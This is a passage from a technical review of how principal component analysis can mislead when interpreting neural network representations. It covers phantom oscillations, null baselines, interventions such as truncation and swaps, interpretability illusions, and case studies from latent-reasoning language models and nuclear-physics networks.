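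The model has only one political issue, although a reader of such a plot might take the second axis for another. The line bends because the measured distances level off as members grow further apart. If the distances between members were known exactly, scaling would put the members back on a straight line. Diaconis and colleagues instead used the dissimilarity 1 − exp(−d), where d is the share of votes on which two members disagreed. This is accurate for similar members but understates large differences. In a small simulation in *Horseshoes in multi-dimensional scaling*, capping the large distances bends the map into a horseshoe.

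It is a mistake to interpret each axis separately, but the horseshoe as a whole is still informative, because the model predicts that members of a party lie along it in order of ideology. In the real data, the most extreme members were slightly in from the tips.

The same waves appear in genetics. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and his colleagues mapped the principal components of human genetic variation and interpreted the gradients and waves as traces of ancient migrations. John Novembre and Matthew Stephens showed in 2008 that similar maps arise when people mix only with their neighbours at a constant rate, so that genetic similarity falls with distance. The maps are therefore not independent evidence of the migrations, though the migrations may still have happened.

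Shifts in time have the same effect as smoothness. In a blog post, Konstantin (2012) made 1,000 copies of one signal, shifted each by a random amount, and found that the leading components were sine and cosine waves. When the random shifts wrap around at the ends, the covariance between two time points depends only on the interval between them. Any covariance matrix with this property has sine and cosine waves as eigenvectors, whatever the shape of the original signal. A single brief pulse that occurs at different times in different trials can therefore produce components that oscillate from beginning to end.

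Where the waves appear depends on whether time runs along the rows or the columns of the data matrix. In Konstantin's example, each row is a whole signal and each column is a time point, so the waves are in the principal directions v_k. In a trajectory of hidden vectors, each row is a time point, so the waves are in the scores z_k.

In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, a commentary on Shinn's paper, Dyer and Kording (2023) point out that slow change over time and space is almost universal. Many different datasets therefore have similar principal components, so the components alone reveal little about what generated the data. They recommend models whose assumptions fit the data better, such as models that recognise a pattern wherever it occurs, but warn that more flexible methods can mislead too. One of their examples is jPCA, a variant of PCA that looks for rotations in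 neural activity and can find them even where there are none.

### Latent reasoning in COCONUT and CODI

Duraipandian and colleagues plotted trajectories of six latent steps from two versions of GPT-2 small trained to solve grade-school maths problems. One version, COCONUT, feeds its last hidden state back in as the next input, and its training gradually replaces written reasoning steps with latent ones. The other, CODI, learns in a single stage, with the same network acting as a teacher that reasons in words and a student that reasons in hidden vectors.

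In both models, a leading component followed the step number. In COCONUT it was the second component, with the first two steps grouped at the bottom of the plot, the last two at the top and the middle steps between them. In CODI it was the first, with early steps on the left and late steps on the right. COCONUT's correct and incorrect runs followed almost identical average paths, and the plot did not separate them. The researchers conclude that the principal directions encode the phase of reasoning.

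This analysis pooled thousands of runs, so the result for a single random walk does not apply directly. If each run were an independent random walk, it would move in its own directions, and the pooled data would have no step axis. The axis therefore reflects a real property of these networks, which follow a similar path on different problems.

The shared path is less informative about reasoning because it consists of six average states, and PCA on six ordered points easily produces an axis that resembles time. In a random walk with six states, the first component explains 64% of the variance and correlates at 0.995 with step number. The paper describes the dynamics as non-random but reports no comparison with a simulated random walk or shuffled order.

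Their other measurement suggests that the runs are not smooth walks. They computed the cosine between each move and the next, which is about 0 in a high-dimensional random walk and about −0.5 for independent states scattered around a fixed centre. CODI's values were mostly negative, so its states partly jump back and forth. A plausible alternative to a smooth walk is that each latent position has its own typical vector, whatever the problem. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to every input, which could contribute to these differences. "Step number" is therefore a better-supported label for the plot's axis than "phase of reasoning", which would require evidence that the model does a particular kind of work at each step.

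Correct runs had slightly longer paths on average than incorrect ones in both models. Differences between steps may be large enough to push differences between runs into later components. For example, if the step axis has a variance of 9 and correct and incorrect runs lie 2 units apart in another direction, correctness contributes a variance of only 1 in a balanced sample.

### Orbits in recurrent-depth models

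Looped language models, which pass each hidden vector through the same layers repeatedly, produce longer trajectories. Jonas Geiping and colleagues introduced one with 3.5 billion parameters in 2025 and plotted the states of individual tokens on principal components as the number of passes increased. Some states settled at a point, some circled in what the researchers called orbits, and some drifted steadily in one direction.

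They found the same patterns when they started the model from different random states, so the orbits are reproducible. This does not rule out a smooth null, because runs with the same input pass through the same block of layers and could share a smooth path that PCA would bend into the same arch each time.

Three measurements would distinguish an orbit from a phantom oscillation: the distance between states one period apart, the frequencies of the principal components, and their variances. If a token orbits with a period of P passes, h_t and h_{t+P} are close together in the full space, not just in the plot. An orbit also needs two components that oscillate at the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart. In a random walk, each component has a different frequency, and the first has four times the variance of the second.

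The most convenient way to distinguish a real orbit from a random walk is to run the model for longer. A real orbit keeps its period, but component k of a random walk always completes k half-cycles, so its period is 2T/k, where T is the number of passes. Extending the run from 64 passes to 128 would therefore increase the period of a random walk's component 2 from 64 passes to 128.

### When the curve is a real feature

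Some curves in PCA plots reflect geometry that a model has learned from its data. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives the curves for months and years from how often words occur together. The theory covers word embedding models, which learn one vector per word from these frequencies.

Word embedding models approximately learn the leading eigenvectors of a matrix whose entry for words i and j is log(P_ij/(P_i P_j)), where P_ij is the probability that the two words occur near each other, and P_i and P_j are their individual probabilities. An entry is positive when the two words occur together more often than chance. Component k of the embeddings is eigenvector k multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

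For months, each entry depends mainly on the interval between the two months, so the entry for January and March is about the same as the entry for June and August. Moving every month forward by one leaves such a matrix unchanged, and its eigenvectors are waves around the year. Because the year wraps around, the waves come in pairs of a sine and a cosine with equal eigenvalues. Month m then has the coordinates cos(2πm/12) and sin(2πm/12) on the first two components, up to a common scale, so the twelve months lie on a circle.

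Historical years form an open arc because they do not wrap around. Their co-occurrence falls roughly as exp(−Δ/σ), where Δ is the interval between two years and σ sets how quickly it fades. A wave that varies as cos(kx) or sin(kx) along the timeline has a variance proportional to 1/(1 + σ²k²), the same form as the eigenvalues in the roll-call model. For fast waves (large k), the variance is nearly proportional to 1/k², as in a random walk. The slow waves give the arc its overall shape, and the fast ones add ripples visible in three or more dimensions.

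The predictions matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and, in a less formal comparison, the internal vectors of large language models. Karkada and colleagues also removed all co-occurrences between months from the matrix. With 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words, the months still formed a circle in the right order (the analysis left out "May", which has other meanings). Other words supply the missing information. For example, "ski" occurs more often with December than with August. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order, but number words were not.

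In these models, months that are closer in the calendar really do have closer vectors, so the circle is neither noise nor a distortion by PCA. But the circle reflects a property that Konstantin's shifted signals also have, which is that similarity depends only on separation. We therefore cannot tell from the shape alone whether a model learned a calendar or PCA summarised smooth data.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) went further by studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks the number of characters since the last line break. In text with a fixed line width, a language model has to predict where each line breaks, although it receives tokens and cannot see the page.

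In a PCA of the average layer-2 hidden vectors for each count from 1 to 150, six components held 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages formed a twisting curve that resembled a helix. A linear probe on the vectors after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, but a high R² does not imply that the vectors lie along a straight line. In a random walk, the first principal component score, z_1, alone explains 98.6% of the variance in step number, even though the path never continues in the same direction.

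The similarities between the averages showed a pattern that Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. Vectors for neighbouring counts are similar, those for counts further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those for counts further apart still are similar again. They explain it with a circle of 150 unit vectors, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. These vectors fit easily in 150 dimensions, but when PCA reduces them to five, it keeps only the constant and the two slowest pairs of waves.

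If the five dimensions have equal weight, the cosine between two points separated by an angle φ on the circle is (1 + 2cos φ + 2cos 2φ)/5. The cosine starts at 1, reaches 0 at 72 degrees, drops to −0.25 at about 105 degrees and rises to 0.2 on the opposite side of the circle. This rise and fall, called ringing, results from fitting a curve with many distinguishable points into few dimensions.

The curve also keeps the vectors at similar lengths and neighbouring counts apart. On a straight line, 150 counts would need either very long vectors or very small gaps, and the network's normalisation steps would reduce differences in length. A curve lets the network compare quantities by rotation as well. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, with a slight offset, with the curve for the line width, which signals that the end of the line is near.

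Interventions provide the evidence that these curves affect the model's predictions. Deleting the leading components of the count averages strongly affected the model's loss only where the next token was a line break. In one prompt, the researchers replaced the average vector for the current count, 42, with the average for another count. Doing this only within the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

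### Checks for ordered data

A curve in a PCA plot may not exist in the full space, and even if it does, the label may not be what varies along it. In COCONUT and CODI, the first two components are related to the step number but carry little information about correctness. Distances in the full space help show whether the curve exists there. Testing whether the label is what varies along it requires a null baseline as smooth as the real data, or a comparison in which the label and the step number differ.

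To simulate a smooth null, a researcher can take the steps between neighbouring states, reverse each with probability one half, and add them up again. This gives a new trajectory with the same step lengths but no consistent drift. Repeating this several hundred times shows the range of explained variance ratios, curve shapes and label correlations that smoothness alone would produce. Shuffling the order of the steps without reversing them gives a different null, which keeps the drift and ends where the real run ended.

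States in the null simulation need to depend on earlier states as strongly as they do in the data. If the trajectories return to a centre, the simulation needs a pull towards it, with α estimated by predicting each state from the previous one. A random walk without this pull would produce larger waves than the data could, making the test too strict. For pooled runs with a common path, reversing the same steps in every run preserves what the runs have in common.

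When a label changes during a run, shuffling its values across the steps destroys its smoothness and makes almost any smooth label look significant. A better baseline swaps whole label sequences between runs of the same length. If confidence has a correlation of 0.95 with z_1 in its own run and 0.94 after the swap, nearly all of the match comes from the rise in confidence that the runs share, and little is specific to the run.

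Comparing runs at a fixed step avoids the problem. For COCONUT, this would mean fitting PCA only to the states at, say, the fourth latent step, with one point for each problem. The step number is then constant, so it cannot produce an axis or a gradient. When runs differ in length, the researcher must choose whether to match them by steps from the start, steps to the end or the fraction completed. A result that appears under only one of these choices may reflect run length.

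Removing the effect of step number before PCA keeps all the states. With many runs, the usual method is to subtract the average state across all runs at each step. In the example with variances of 9 and 1, this removes the step axis and can make correctness the first component. If the runs have different lengths, only the long ones contribute to the averages at late steps, so the subtraction may still mix step number with length.

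Subtracting a straight-line trend is less effective. In a single long random walk, it removes 60% of the variance, but cos(2πt/T), another spurious oscillation, then becomes the first component and accounts for 38% of the remaining variance. Ecologists had a similar problem with horseshoe-shaped curves and developed detrending methods that remove the arch as well as the main gradient.

Like controlling for length, subtracting step averages can erase a real target. This happens when the target rises the same way in every run. Separating two quantities that change together requires runs in which they vary separately. Gurnee and colleagues created these by wrapping the same kinds of text at widths from 15 to 150 characters. The 42nd character is near the end of a line in some of these texts and near the beginning in others, so the number of characters so far can be distinguished from the number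 remaining.

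## Testing whether the model uses a component

A component can track the target closely, pass every check for chance and smoothness, and still have no effect on the output. To find out whether a network uses the component, researchers have to change the hidden vector and see whether the prediction changes. The explained variance ratio can't replace this test, because properties that matter equally to a network's outputs often account for very different amounts of variance.

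### Equal use, unequal variance

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small four-layer network on lists of 32 binary numbers. The network had one output for an easy property, the value of a single input, and another for a hard property, whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. The properties were statistically independent, and each was true half the time. The network learned both perfectly, including on held-out inputs.

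*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly the network represented each property by predicting the last hidden vector from the property's value and recording the share of variance explained. This share was over 50% for the easy property and around 5% for the hard one. In a plot of the first two components, the inputs form two clusters that match the easy property exactly, and the hard property is not visible. Someone who saw only the plot would conclude that the network computes only the easy property.

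The imbalance comes from training. The task itself does not favour the easy property at the last layer, since both outputs are linear and both properties have the same variance. The network learned the easy property almost at once, and the variance due to it kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. Training the hard property first narrowed the gap but did not close it. Part of the remaining gap exists because a network can compute the hard property in several ways, each with its own intermediate patterns. When the researchers trained the hard property first and counted the variance due to all 16 combinations of the four relevant inputs, the gap vanished.

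Rare properties also accounted for less variance than common ones, partly because of simple arithmetic. If a yes-or-no property moves the hidden vector by a distance δ and is true for a fraction p of inputs, it contributes p(1 − p)δ² to the variance. Lowering p from 50% to 10% cuts this by almost two thirds, even if the network processes the property in exactly the same way.

The preference for simple properties has exceptions. In image networks with residual connections, an object's shape accounted for more variance than its colour, although colour was easier to learn. Small networks trained with dropout and the Adam optimiser ended up slightly favouring the hard property.

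Lampinen and colleagues then checked that the network used both representations. For each property, they took the difference between the hidden vectors predicted for "present" and "absent" and added or subtracted multiples of it. A large enough move flipped every label for that property. The other property's labels stayed the same unless the move was along the hard direction and extremely large. The hard property needed smaller moves, which fits its smaller variance. If one balanced property has ten times the variance of another, its two groups of inputs are √10, or about 3.2, times as far apart.

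Variance still affects any model trained later on the same vectors. The researchers trained new classifiers to predict a label that both properties predicted equally well. When both were highly predictive, the classifiers relied mainly on the easy property.

### Perpendicular axes and overlapping features

A property that accounts for a lot of the variance may still not have its own component, because principal directions are perpendicular and their scores are uncorrelated, and a network's features need not meet either condition.

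Suppose a layer stores the sentiment x and the formality y of a text along two directions 60 degrees apart, and that x and y are independent, each with variance 1. The first principal direction lies midway between the two and accounts for 75% of the variance, and its score is 0.87(x + y). The second accounts for the other 25%, and its score is 0.5(x − y). Each component has an absolute correlation of 0.71 with both features, so neither component isolates sentiment or formality.

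Correlated values have the same effect even when their directions are perpendicular, as with the two torques whose sum and difference became the components. If the variances are equal, a correlation of 0.05 turns the first component to 45 degrees from each direction, given enough data to estimate it.

An intervention on a component needs at least two measurements, one of the target and one of something the component is not supposed to affect. Suppose a researcher labels the first component "sentiment", removes it, and finds that the network no longer recognises sentiment. This doesn't confirm the label, because the network has lost formality as well. Only 0.5(x − y) remains, so the network can't tell a cheerful, formal text from a gloomy, casual one.

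### Keeping the first k components

Truncation tests how much of the network's performance the leading components can support.

1. Compute h̄ and the directions v_1, v_2, … from a reference set.
2. Run the network on new inputs up to the chosen layer, and replace each h with h̄ + z_1v_1 + … + z_kv_k.
3. Run the remaining layers on the new vector without changing their weights.
4. Record the accuracy for each k, and how often the output agrees with that of the original network.

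In the experiment with easy and hard properties, keeping two components was enough for perfect accuracy on the easy property, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four. When they dropped the leading components instead, accuracy fell less on the hard property than on the easy one. Adding more easy properties to the task pushed the hard one into later and later components.

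If the network still performs well when only the first k components are kept, those components contain enough information for the tested inputs, in a form that the later layers can use, but the network may not use all of them. If performance collapses, either the network depends on something in the omitted components or the truncated vectors are too unusual for its later layers to process. A jump in performance between k = 3 and k = 4 shows more specifically that component 4 adds something to the first three.

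Some studies train a new classifier on the truncated vectors instead of running the rest of the network. Harley, Stinis and colleagues did this in *Exploring Learned Representations of Neural Networks with Principal Component Analysis* (2023), using a ResNet-18 that sorts images into ten classes with 92.5% accuracy. They projected the activations of each block of layers onto the first few components and trained three kinds of classifier on the result. In the last three of the eight blocks, two or three components were enough to reach 90% of the best accuracy. Throughout the second half of the network, the components needed to reach that level accounted for only 20% to 40% of the variance. In earlier blocks, a linear classifier kept improving as low-variance components were added, so those components also contained information about the classes.

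Even when a small share of the variance is sufficient, the rest may still be relevant. After full neural collapse, ten classes occupy nine directions with equal variance, about 11% each. Two or three of these directions hold 22% to 33% of the variance, close to the range that Harley and colleagues found, but the other six or seven also separate the classes.

A new classifier can also succeed where the network would fail. Suppose only one component of the collapsed network remains, and the ten classes lie at ten different points along it. A nearest-neighbour classifier can tell all ten apart. The network's own readout gives class c the score a_c z_1, plus a constant shared by all classes. The class with the largest a_c always wins when z_1 is positive, and the class with the smallest a_c wins when it is negative, so the network would predict only two of the ten classes. Retraining therefore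 tests only whether the classes can be decoded from the components, and testing whether the network can use them requires running its original layers.

### Removing one component

To test a single component, researchers subtract z_k v_k from each hidden vector, which sets the component's score to its mean of zero, and then run the remaining layers. With a linear readout at the last layer, the readout weights already show whether the model uses the component. The experiment is needed for earlier layers and nonlinear heads.

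The score needs to be centred because setting an uncentred coordinate to zero can move hidden vectors far outside their usual range. Suppose the vectors have an average coordinate of 10 along v_k and a standard deviation of 1. Setting the centred score to zero moves a typical vector by about one standard deviation. Setting the uncentred coordinate v_k·h to zero moves it by about ten, and the network may fail simply because it never receives such vectors.

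If removing a component lowers performance, the later layers depend on that component when the rest of the representation is left intact. But removing a high-variance component changes the vectors more than removing a low-variance one, so some damage is likely whatever the component encodes. Removing other components of similar variance gives a fairer comparison than removing a random direction, which usually has much less variance.

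If removing the component does not change performance, the network may still use it when nothing else supplies the same information. Two components of one layer can't be linear copies of each other, because their scores are uncorrelated. However, a transformer may hold the same information at another token, where a later attention layer can read it. Removing the component at every token, or in several layers at once, tests for these other sources.

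Swapping a component's score is often more informative than removing the component, because a swap tests for a specific change in the output. The researcher replaces z_k with a second input's score on the same component. If the component represents age and the network uses it, giving a 20-year-old's vector the score of a 50-year-old should raise the predicted age. Removal tests only whether performance gets worse, which can happen for many reasons.

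### Moving along one component

A sweep shows how the output changes as the score on one component varies. The researcher feeds h̄ + c v_k to the later layers for values of c from, say, −2σ_k to 2σ_k. Starting from the mean vector h̄ keeps every other score at zero. Plotting the output against c gives a response curve. Physicists have used both truncation and sweeps on networks trained on nuclear data.

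A curve that rises or falls shows that, near the mean, the later layers respond to changes along the direction. How much this matters depends on the size of the response. If moving from −σ_k to σ_k changes the predicted age by half a year while predictions typically vary by fifteen years, the network is sensitive to the component, but the component has little effect on its predictions.

A flat curve is weak evidence that the component has no effect. Suppose the output is z_1 × z_2. A sweep along the first component with z_2 fixed at zero gives zero everywhere, and so does a sweep along the second with z_1 fixed at zero. Yet the output depends on both components for almost every real input. Repeating the sweep from a few dozen actual hidden vectors would reveal the effect, because the curve would rise for some inputs and fall for others.

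### Vectors the network never produces

All of these interventions can produce hidden vectors that no real input would. The later layers were trained on vectors from real inputs, so their response to other vectors may reveal little about how the network normally works.

Moving a vector along a principal component limits how far it shifts relative to the spread of the data. The variance of the data along any unit vector u is Σ (u·v_j)²σ_j², which is at least (u·v_k)²σ_k². A move of one standard deviation along v_k therefore never shifts a vector by more than one standard deviation in any other direction. This limit need not hold for a direction found by a probe. If the standard deviation along that direction is only 0.5, a move of 3 units shifts the vector by six standard deviations.

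When the data are curved, an edited vector can stay within the normal range in every direction and still be unlike any real vector. In some models, the vectors for the twelve months lie on a circle, and their mean is at the centre, where there is no month. A sweep along the first component passes through this empty region. Removing the second component flattens the circle onto a line, so pairs of months on opposite sides of the line land on the same point.

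Removing a component made of massive activations also changes the length by which normalisation divides. If a token's vector has length 3,000 along v_1 and 50 in all other directions combined, removing the v_1 part before normalisation makes the rest 60 times as large after normalisation as it would otherwise be. The output could therefore change drastically even if v_1 contains no information about the target.

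Researchers can check whether edited vectors resemble real ones by measuring the distance from each edited vector to the nearest real one and comparing it with the typical distance between real neighbours. In a swap, choosing donor inputs that differ from the original input only in the target keeps the edited vectors closer to real ones.

### A two-dimensional slice of a maze solver

Researchers sometimes vary two components at once and colour the plane by the network's output. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (Inui, Konishi and Kawahara, 2026) includes such a map for EqR, a looped network that solves mazes. The network ran for 512 updates on one maze of 30 × 30 cells. The part of its state used for readout has 128 numbers per cell, or 115,200 in total. The researchers fitted PCA to the 513 states, including the starting one, and the first two components held 77.0% of the variance. In the plane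 of these two components, the path of the states repeatedly traced a loop.

To colour the background, they placed a grid of 400 × 260 points on the plane and reconstructed a full state for each point, with the other components fixed at their means. They then applied the network's original readout to each state and counted the point as correct only if all 900 cells of the predicted maze were right. The map shows a correct region and an incorrect one, and the path crosses between them.

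The background is a slice through a space with many more dimensions, whereas the path is a projection from that space, so two states can appear at the same point of the plot and produce different predictions. This network's readout is linear, so for each cell the margin between the right label and a wrong one is a constant plus a weighted sum of the scores. Suppose the margin for one cell is 1 + z_1 − 2z_3. The background fixes z_3 at zero, so at the centre of the map the margin is 1 and the cell is correct. A real state at the same point with z_3 = 1 has a margin of −1, so its prediction is wrong although the background shows the cell as correct. In general, the omitted components shift each boundary line parallel to itself, by a different amount for every state on the path.

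Inui and colleagues point out that the omitted components can change the prediction at the same plotted point, and they also applied the readout directly to each actual state, without reconstructing it from PCA. These predictions also switched repeatedly between correct and incorrect, which confirms the plot's main result for that maze. The exact shape of the boundary remains unknown. The share of actual states whose prediction matches the background colour beneath them would show how far the details of the map can be trusted.

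Other mazes were unstable too. In 14.7% of the test mazes, the state was still changing noticeably near the end of the run. In 83% of those, the prediction changed at least once over the last 64 updates.

### Interpretability illusions

Several studies published between 2021 and 2024 described "interpretability illusions", in which a direction or a simplified model seems to explain a network but does not.

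Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested the common practice of naming a direction by reading the inputs that lie furthest along it. They used BERT, a 2018 language model, and sentences from four collections. For one hidden unit, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described historical events with dates, and those from novels described characters taking something out of a pocket or bag.

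Annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were random or had scored highest on a hidden unit or random direction. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for hidden units and 82% of the sets for random directions, compared with 14% of the randomly drawn sets. Each unit had about 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. The researchers did not test principal components, but given the result for random directions, a component that was pure noise would probably also have a readable theme at its ends.

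The researchers traced the patterns partly to BERT placing similar sentences close together, so that the furthest sentences in any direction tend to be neighbours with a common topic. The four collections also occupy separate regions of the space, so this topic differs from one collection to another. Some directions did keep a meaning across collections. The frequency of a word rose or fell steadily along a hidden unit for 23% to 30% of the word-unit pairs tested within a single collection, but for only 1.9% in all four. The researchers recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets, and this advice also applies to a component named after its extreme inputs.

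*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023) examines transformers trained on tasks such as matching nested brackets. The researchers kept only the top principal components of the keys and queries, the vectors that determine which tokens attend to which. The simplified model could still behave accurately on inputs like those in training, but it failed to generalise properly to harder test sets, so it was a less faithful description of the original on unfamiliar inputs.

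Lampinen and colleagues later suggested an explanation. Harder inputs may depend on more complex features, which tend to have less variance, so truncation removes them first. Their own truncation experiment did not involve unfamiliar inputs, but their suggestion is a reason to repeat any truncation test on inputs harder than those used to fit the components.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that swapping a coordinate can create the illusion that a model uses the corresponding direction. In a task where a language model has to complete a sentence with the right person's name, swapping the coordinate along one direction in a feed-forward layer strongly changed the predictions, but swapping the layer's whole output did not. The swap along the single direction had activated a normally dormant pathway.

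A network with three hidden units shows how this can happen. For an input x, let the units be p = x, q = 0 and r = x, and let the output be 2q + r. The network ignores p, and q would affect the output but is always 0, so the output depends on x only through r. Suppose we replace the coordinate along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value for another input x′. This changes q from 0 to (x′ − x)/2 and leaves r unchanged, so the output changes from x to x′.

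| Hidden vector | (p, q, r) | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Input 5 | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Input 1 with the coordinate from input 5 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Input 1 with both p and q from input 5 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |

The direction in the third row combines a unit that has no effect on the output with one that never varies. Copying both units in full leaves the output at 1. The third row still looks like a perfect result, because its output is exactly what input 5 would give.

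In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov et al.'s definition. They also attributed the illusions found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. Both papers discuss directions that researchers find by optimising the effect of the swap. This optimisation favours any direction that changes the output, including one that acts through a dormant pathway.

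Leading principal components are less prone to this problem. In the example, q has no variance, so no component with nonzero variance can include it, and the first component is (1, 0, 1)/√2. More generally, a one-standard-deviation move along a component can't push a nearly constant direction beyond its usual range, though a large move might.

### PCA in benchmarks

*AxBench* (2025) compares PCA with other ways of finding directions that a language model uses. It tests how well each method detects a concept in the model's hidden vectors and steers the model towards that concept as it writes. The test material includes answers to similar instructions, written with and without the concept. PCA did worse than most of the baselines on both tasks. This is to be expected, because PCA ignores the concept labels, and the largest differences between texts usually have little to do with any one concept.

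Sparse autoencoders, which express each hidden vector as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set, also did badly at steering. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) have since challenged that conclusion in *Steering LLMs?*. When they used a supervised procedure to select and label the autoencoder's directions, steering came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of additional weights. A low score can therefore result from how researchers chose a direction, as well as from which directions were available. The same may be true of PCA, but they did not test this.

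The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, introduced in *MIB* (2025), comes closer to testing whether the model uses a component. One of its tracks starts from a hypothesis about an intermediate quantity that the model computes before answering. Each method provides a set of coordinates for the hidden vectors. The evaluation then intervenes on the coordinates assigned to that quantity and measures whether the model's behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. For PCA and sparse autoencoders, a separate step learns which coordinates to include, so a low-variance component can be chosen as easily as the first.

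Under these conditions, neither PCA nor sparse autoencoders generally improved on the plain hidden units. Sparse autoencoders generally did worst, apart from baselines that swap the whole vector. PCA often outperformed them, but it did very poorly on multiple-choice question answering. Distributed alignment search gave the best results, and unlike the other two methods, it uses the hypothesis being tested to learn its directions.

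Later work suggests that using a single set of straight axes may be part of the limitation. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers a competition based on the benchmark, reports substantial improvements from methods that used nonlinear functions during training. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides the space of hidden vectors into regions and gives each region its own few directions. On the multiple-choice task, this method beat sparse autoencoders by up to 15 points, and on Gemma, one of the models tested, it also beat PCA and nearly matched the procedure that selects among plain hidden units.

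## Published cases in physics, motor control and language models

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (Kitouni, Nolte et al., 2024) tried to read a scientific theory from principal components. It trained networks to predict the properties of atomic nuclei, then looked for known physics in the components. Physicists have modelled these properties for decades, so there are good formulas to compare the components with. Other researchers have read walking speed, truth and persona from leading components, with evidence ranging from a plot alone to successful interventions.

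### Predicting the properties of 3,363 nuclei

A nucleus consists of Z protons and N neutrons. The dataset covers 3,363 nuclei, with Z from 1 to 118 and N from 0 to 178. The main target is the binding energy, the energy needed to break a nucleus into separate protons and neutrons. The other targets are the charge radius and six energies that describe decays and the removal of single particles. Some networks also predict Z and N, for a total of ten targets.

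The network learns one vector, called an embedding, for each proton number Z and one for each neutron number N, so nothing in the input indicates that 51 comes after 50. A small transformer combines the two embeddings with a vector for the requested target, and a linear readout gives the prediction. The main plots come from a network with two layers and a width of 2,048, trained with a weight decay of 0.01.

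For comparison, the researchers used the semi-empirical mass formula, which treats the nucleus as a drop of liquid:

E_B = a_V A − a_S A^(2/3) − a_C Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a_A (N − Z)²/A + δ(N, Z)

Here A = N + Z, and physicists fit the coefficients to measurements. The first (volume) term makes the binding energy grow with the number of particles. The surface term corrects for particles at the edge, which have fewer neighbours, and the Coulomb term corrects for the repulsion between protons. The asymmetry term lowers the binding energy when Z and N are unequal. The pairing term δ is positive when Z and N are both even, negative when both are odd, and zero otherwise.

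### The helix in the embeddings

On the first three principal components, the proton embeddings form a helix. Proton number rises along the helix's axis, which is the first component (PC0, as Kitouni and colleagues count from zero), and even and odd numbers separate along the third (PC2). The neutron embeddings form a similar helix. The numbers were in order even in networks whose targets did not include Z and N.

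To test whether the network uses these components, the researchers swept two at a time. They illustrate the method with modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. In that task, the number embeddings lie on a circle. The network averages two of them, and its answer depends on which slice of the circle the average falls in.

In the nuclear network, with N fixed at 100, the predicted binding energy changed steadily along the PC0 of the proton embeddings. Changing PC0 raised or lowered the predictions across a whole slice through PC1 and PC2 but left their pattern intact. This is good evidence that the network uses PC0 to represent the general growth of binding energy with nuclear size.

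A second test altered the helix itself. The researchers fitted this curve to the embeddings:

r(t) = r_0 + P t a + R [cos(2πft + φ) u + sin(2πft + φ) v]

The unit vector a points along the axis, u and v are perpendicular to it and to each other, P sets the length, R is the radius and f is the frequency of the turns. The researchers then changed one parameter at a time and ran the network on the altered embeddings. When one particle number is fixed and the other varies, the predicted binding energy relative to A forms an arc.

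| Change to the helix | Effect on the predictions |
|---|---|
| 20% longer or shorter | All predictions shift up or down by a nearly constant amount |
| Radius 50% larger or smaller | The arc becomes sharper or flatter |
| Frequency doubled | Two arcs appear instead of one |

Kitouni and colleagues link the length to the volume term and, more tentatively, the radius to the asymmetry term. In their conclusion they claim to fully describe the algorithms the model uses, but in their appendix they acknowledge that the picture is "not completely clear yet". The appendix fits the evidence better, because the link between radius and asymmetry is based on the shape of the arcs.

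The researchers also tested whether networks with more orderly embeddings along PC0 make better predictions. They measured order as the proportion of neighbouring numbers that appear in ascending order, which would be about one half for a random arrangement. They trained networks on 10% to 90% of the data, with three random seeds for each share. Networks with more orderly embeddings had lower errors on held-out nuclei, but order was unrelated to errors on the training data. The separation between even and odd numbers was also related to the validation error.

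However, each point in this comparison represents all the networks trained on the same share of the data. More data lowers the validation error and may independently improve the order, so the correlation does not show that order causes good predictions. Comparing many networks trained on the same share would be more informative, but three seeds are too few for that.

### The defence against phantom oscillations

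Kitouni and colleagues knew about phantom oscillations and offered two arguments that their components are meaningful.

The first is truncation, where keeping a relatively small number of components of the embeddings or activations recovered most of the network's accuracy. According to the paper, this would not happen if the components were meaningless.

This argument does not rule out phantom oscillations. The first twelve components of a long random walk are phantom oscillations, but a network that received the walk's states would probably still work well with only those twelve, because they account for 95% of the variance. Truncation tests whether the subspace contains enough information, not whether the shape of the curve inside it has been interpreted correctly.

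The second argument is that the patterns differ from phantom oscillations, whose leading components carry the slowest waves. One of the three largest components of the proton embeddings separates even from odd numbers, the fastest possible alternation along the number line. Smoothness cannot explain this, so the defence succeeds for parity.

The evidence for the helix is weaker. A random walk traces a loop on its second and third principal components while moving steadily in one direction along the first, so the middle two thirds of the walk looks like one turn of a helix in three dimensions. The researchers fitted their helix to the part that looked most helical, with Z from 25 to 80 and N from 40 to 120 in the network trained on the mass formula's predictions. This part appears to make only about one turn, since doubling the frequency produced two, so embeddings that simply change smoothly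 could look much the same.

Other results in the paper support the helix better than the defence does. The helix appeared only when binding energy was among the targets, although several other targets produced partial ordering. Without weight decay, the neutron embeddings formed a continuous structure but not a helix, across several seeds. PCA therefore doesn't turn every ordered set of embeddings into a helix. The researchers suggest that weight decay favours a curve around zero because the embeddings can then be far enough apart without having large norms. Gurnee and colleagues gave a similar explanation for the curve that tracks line length in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

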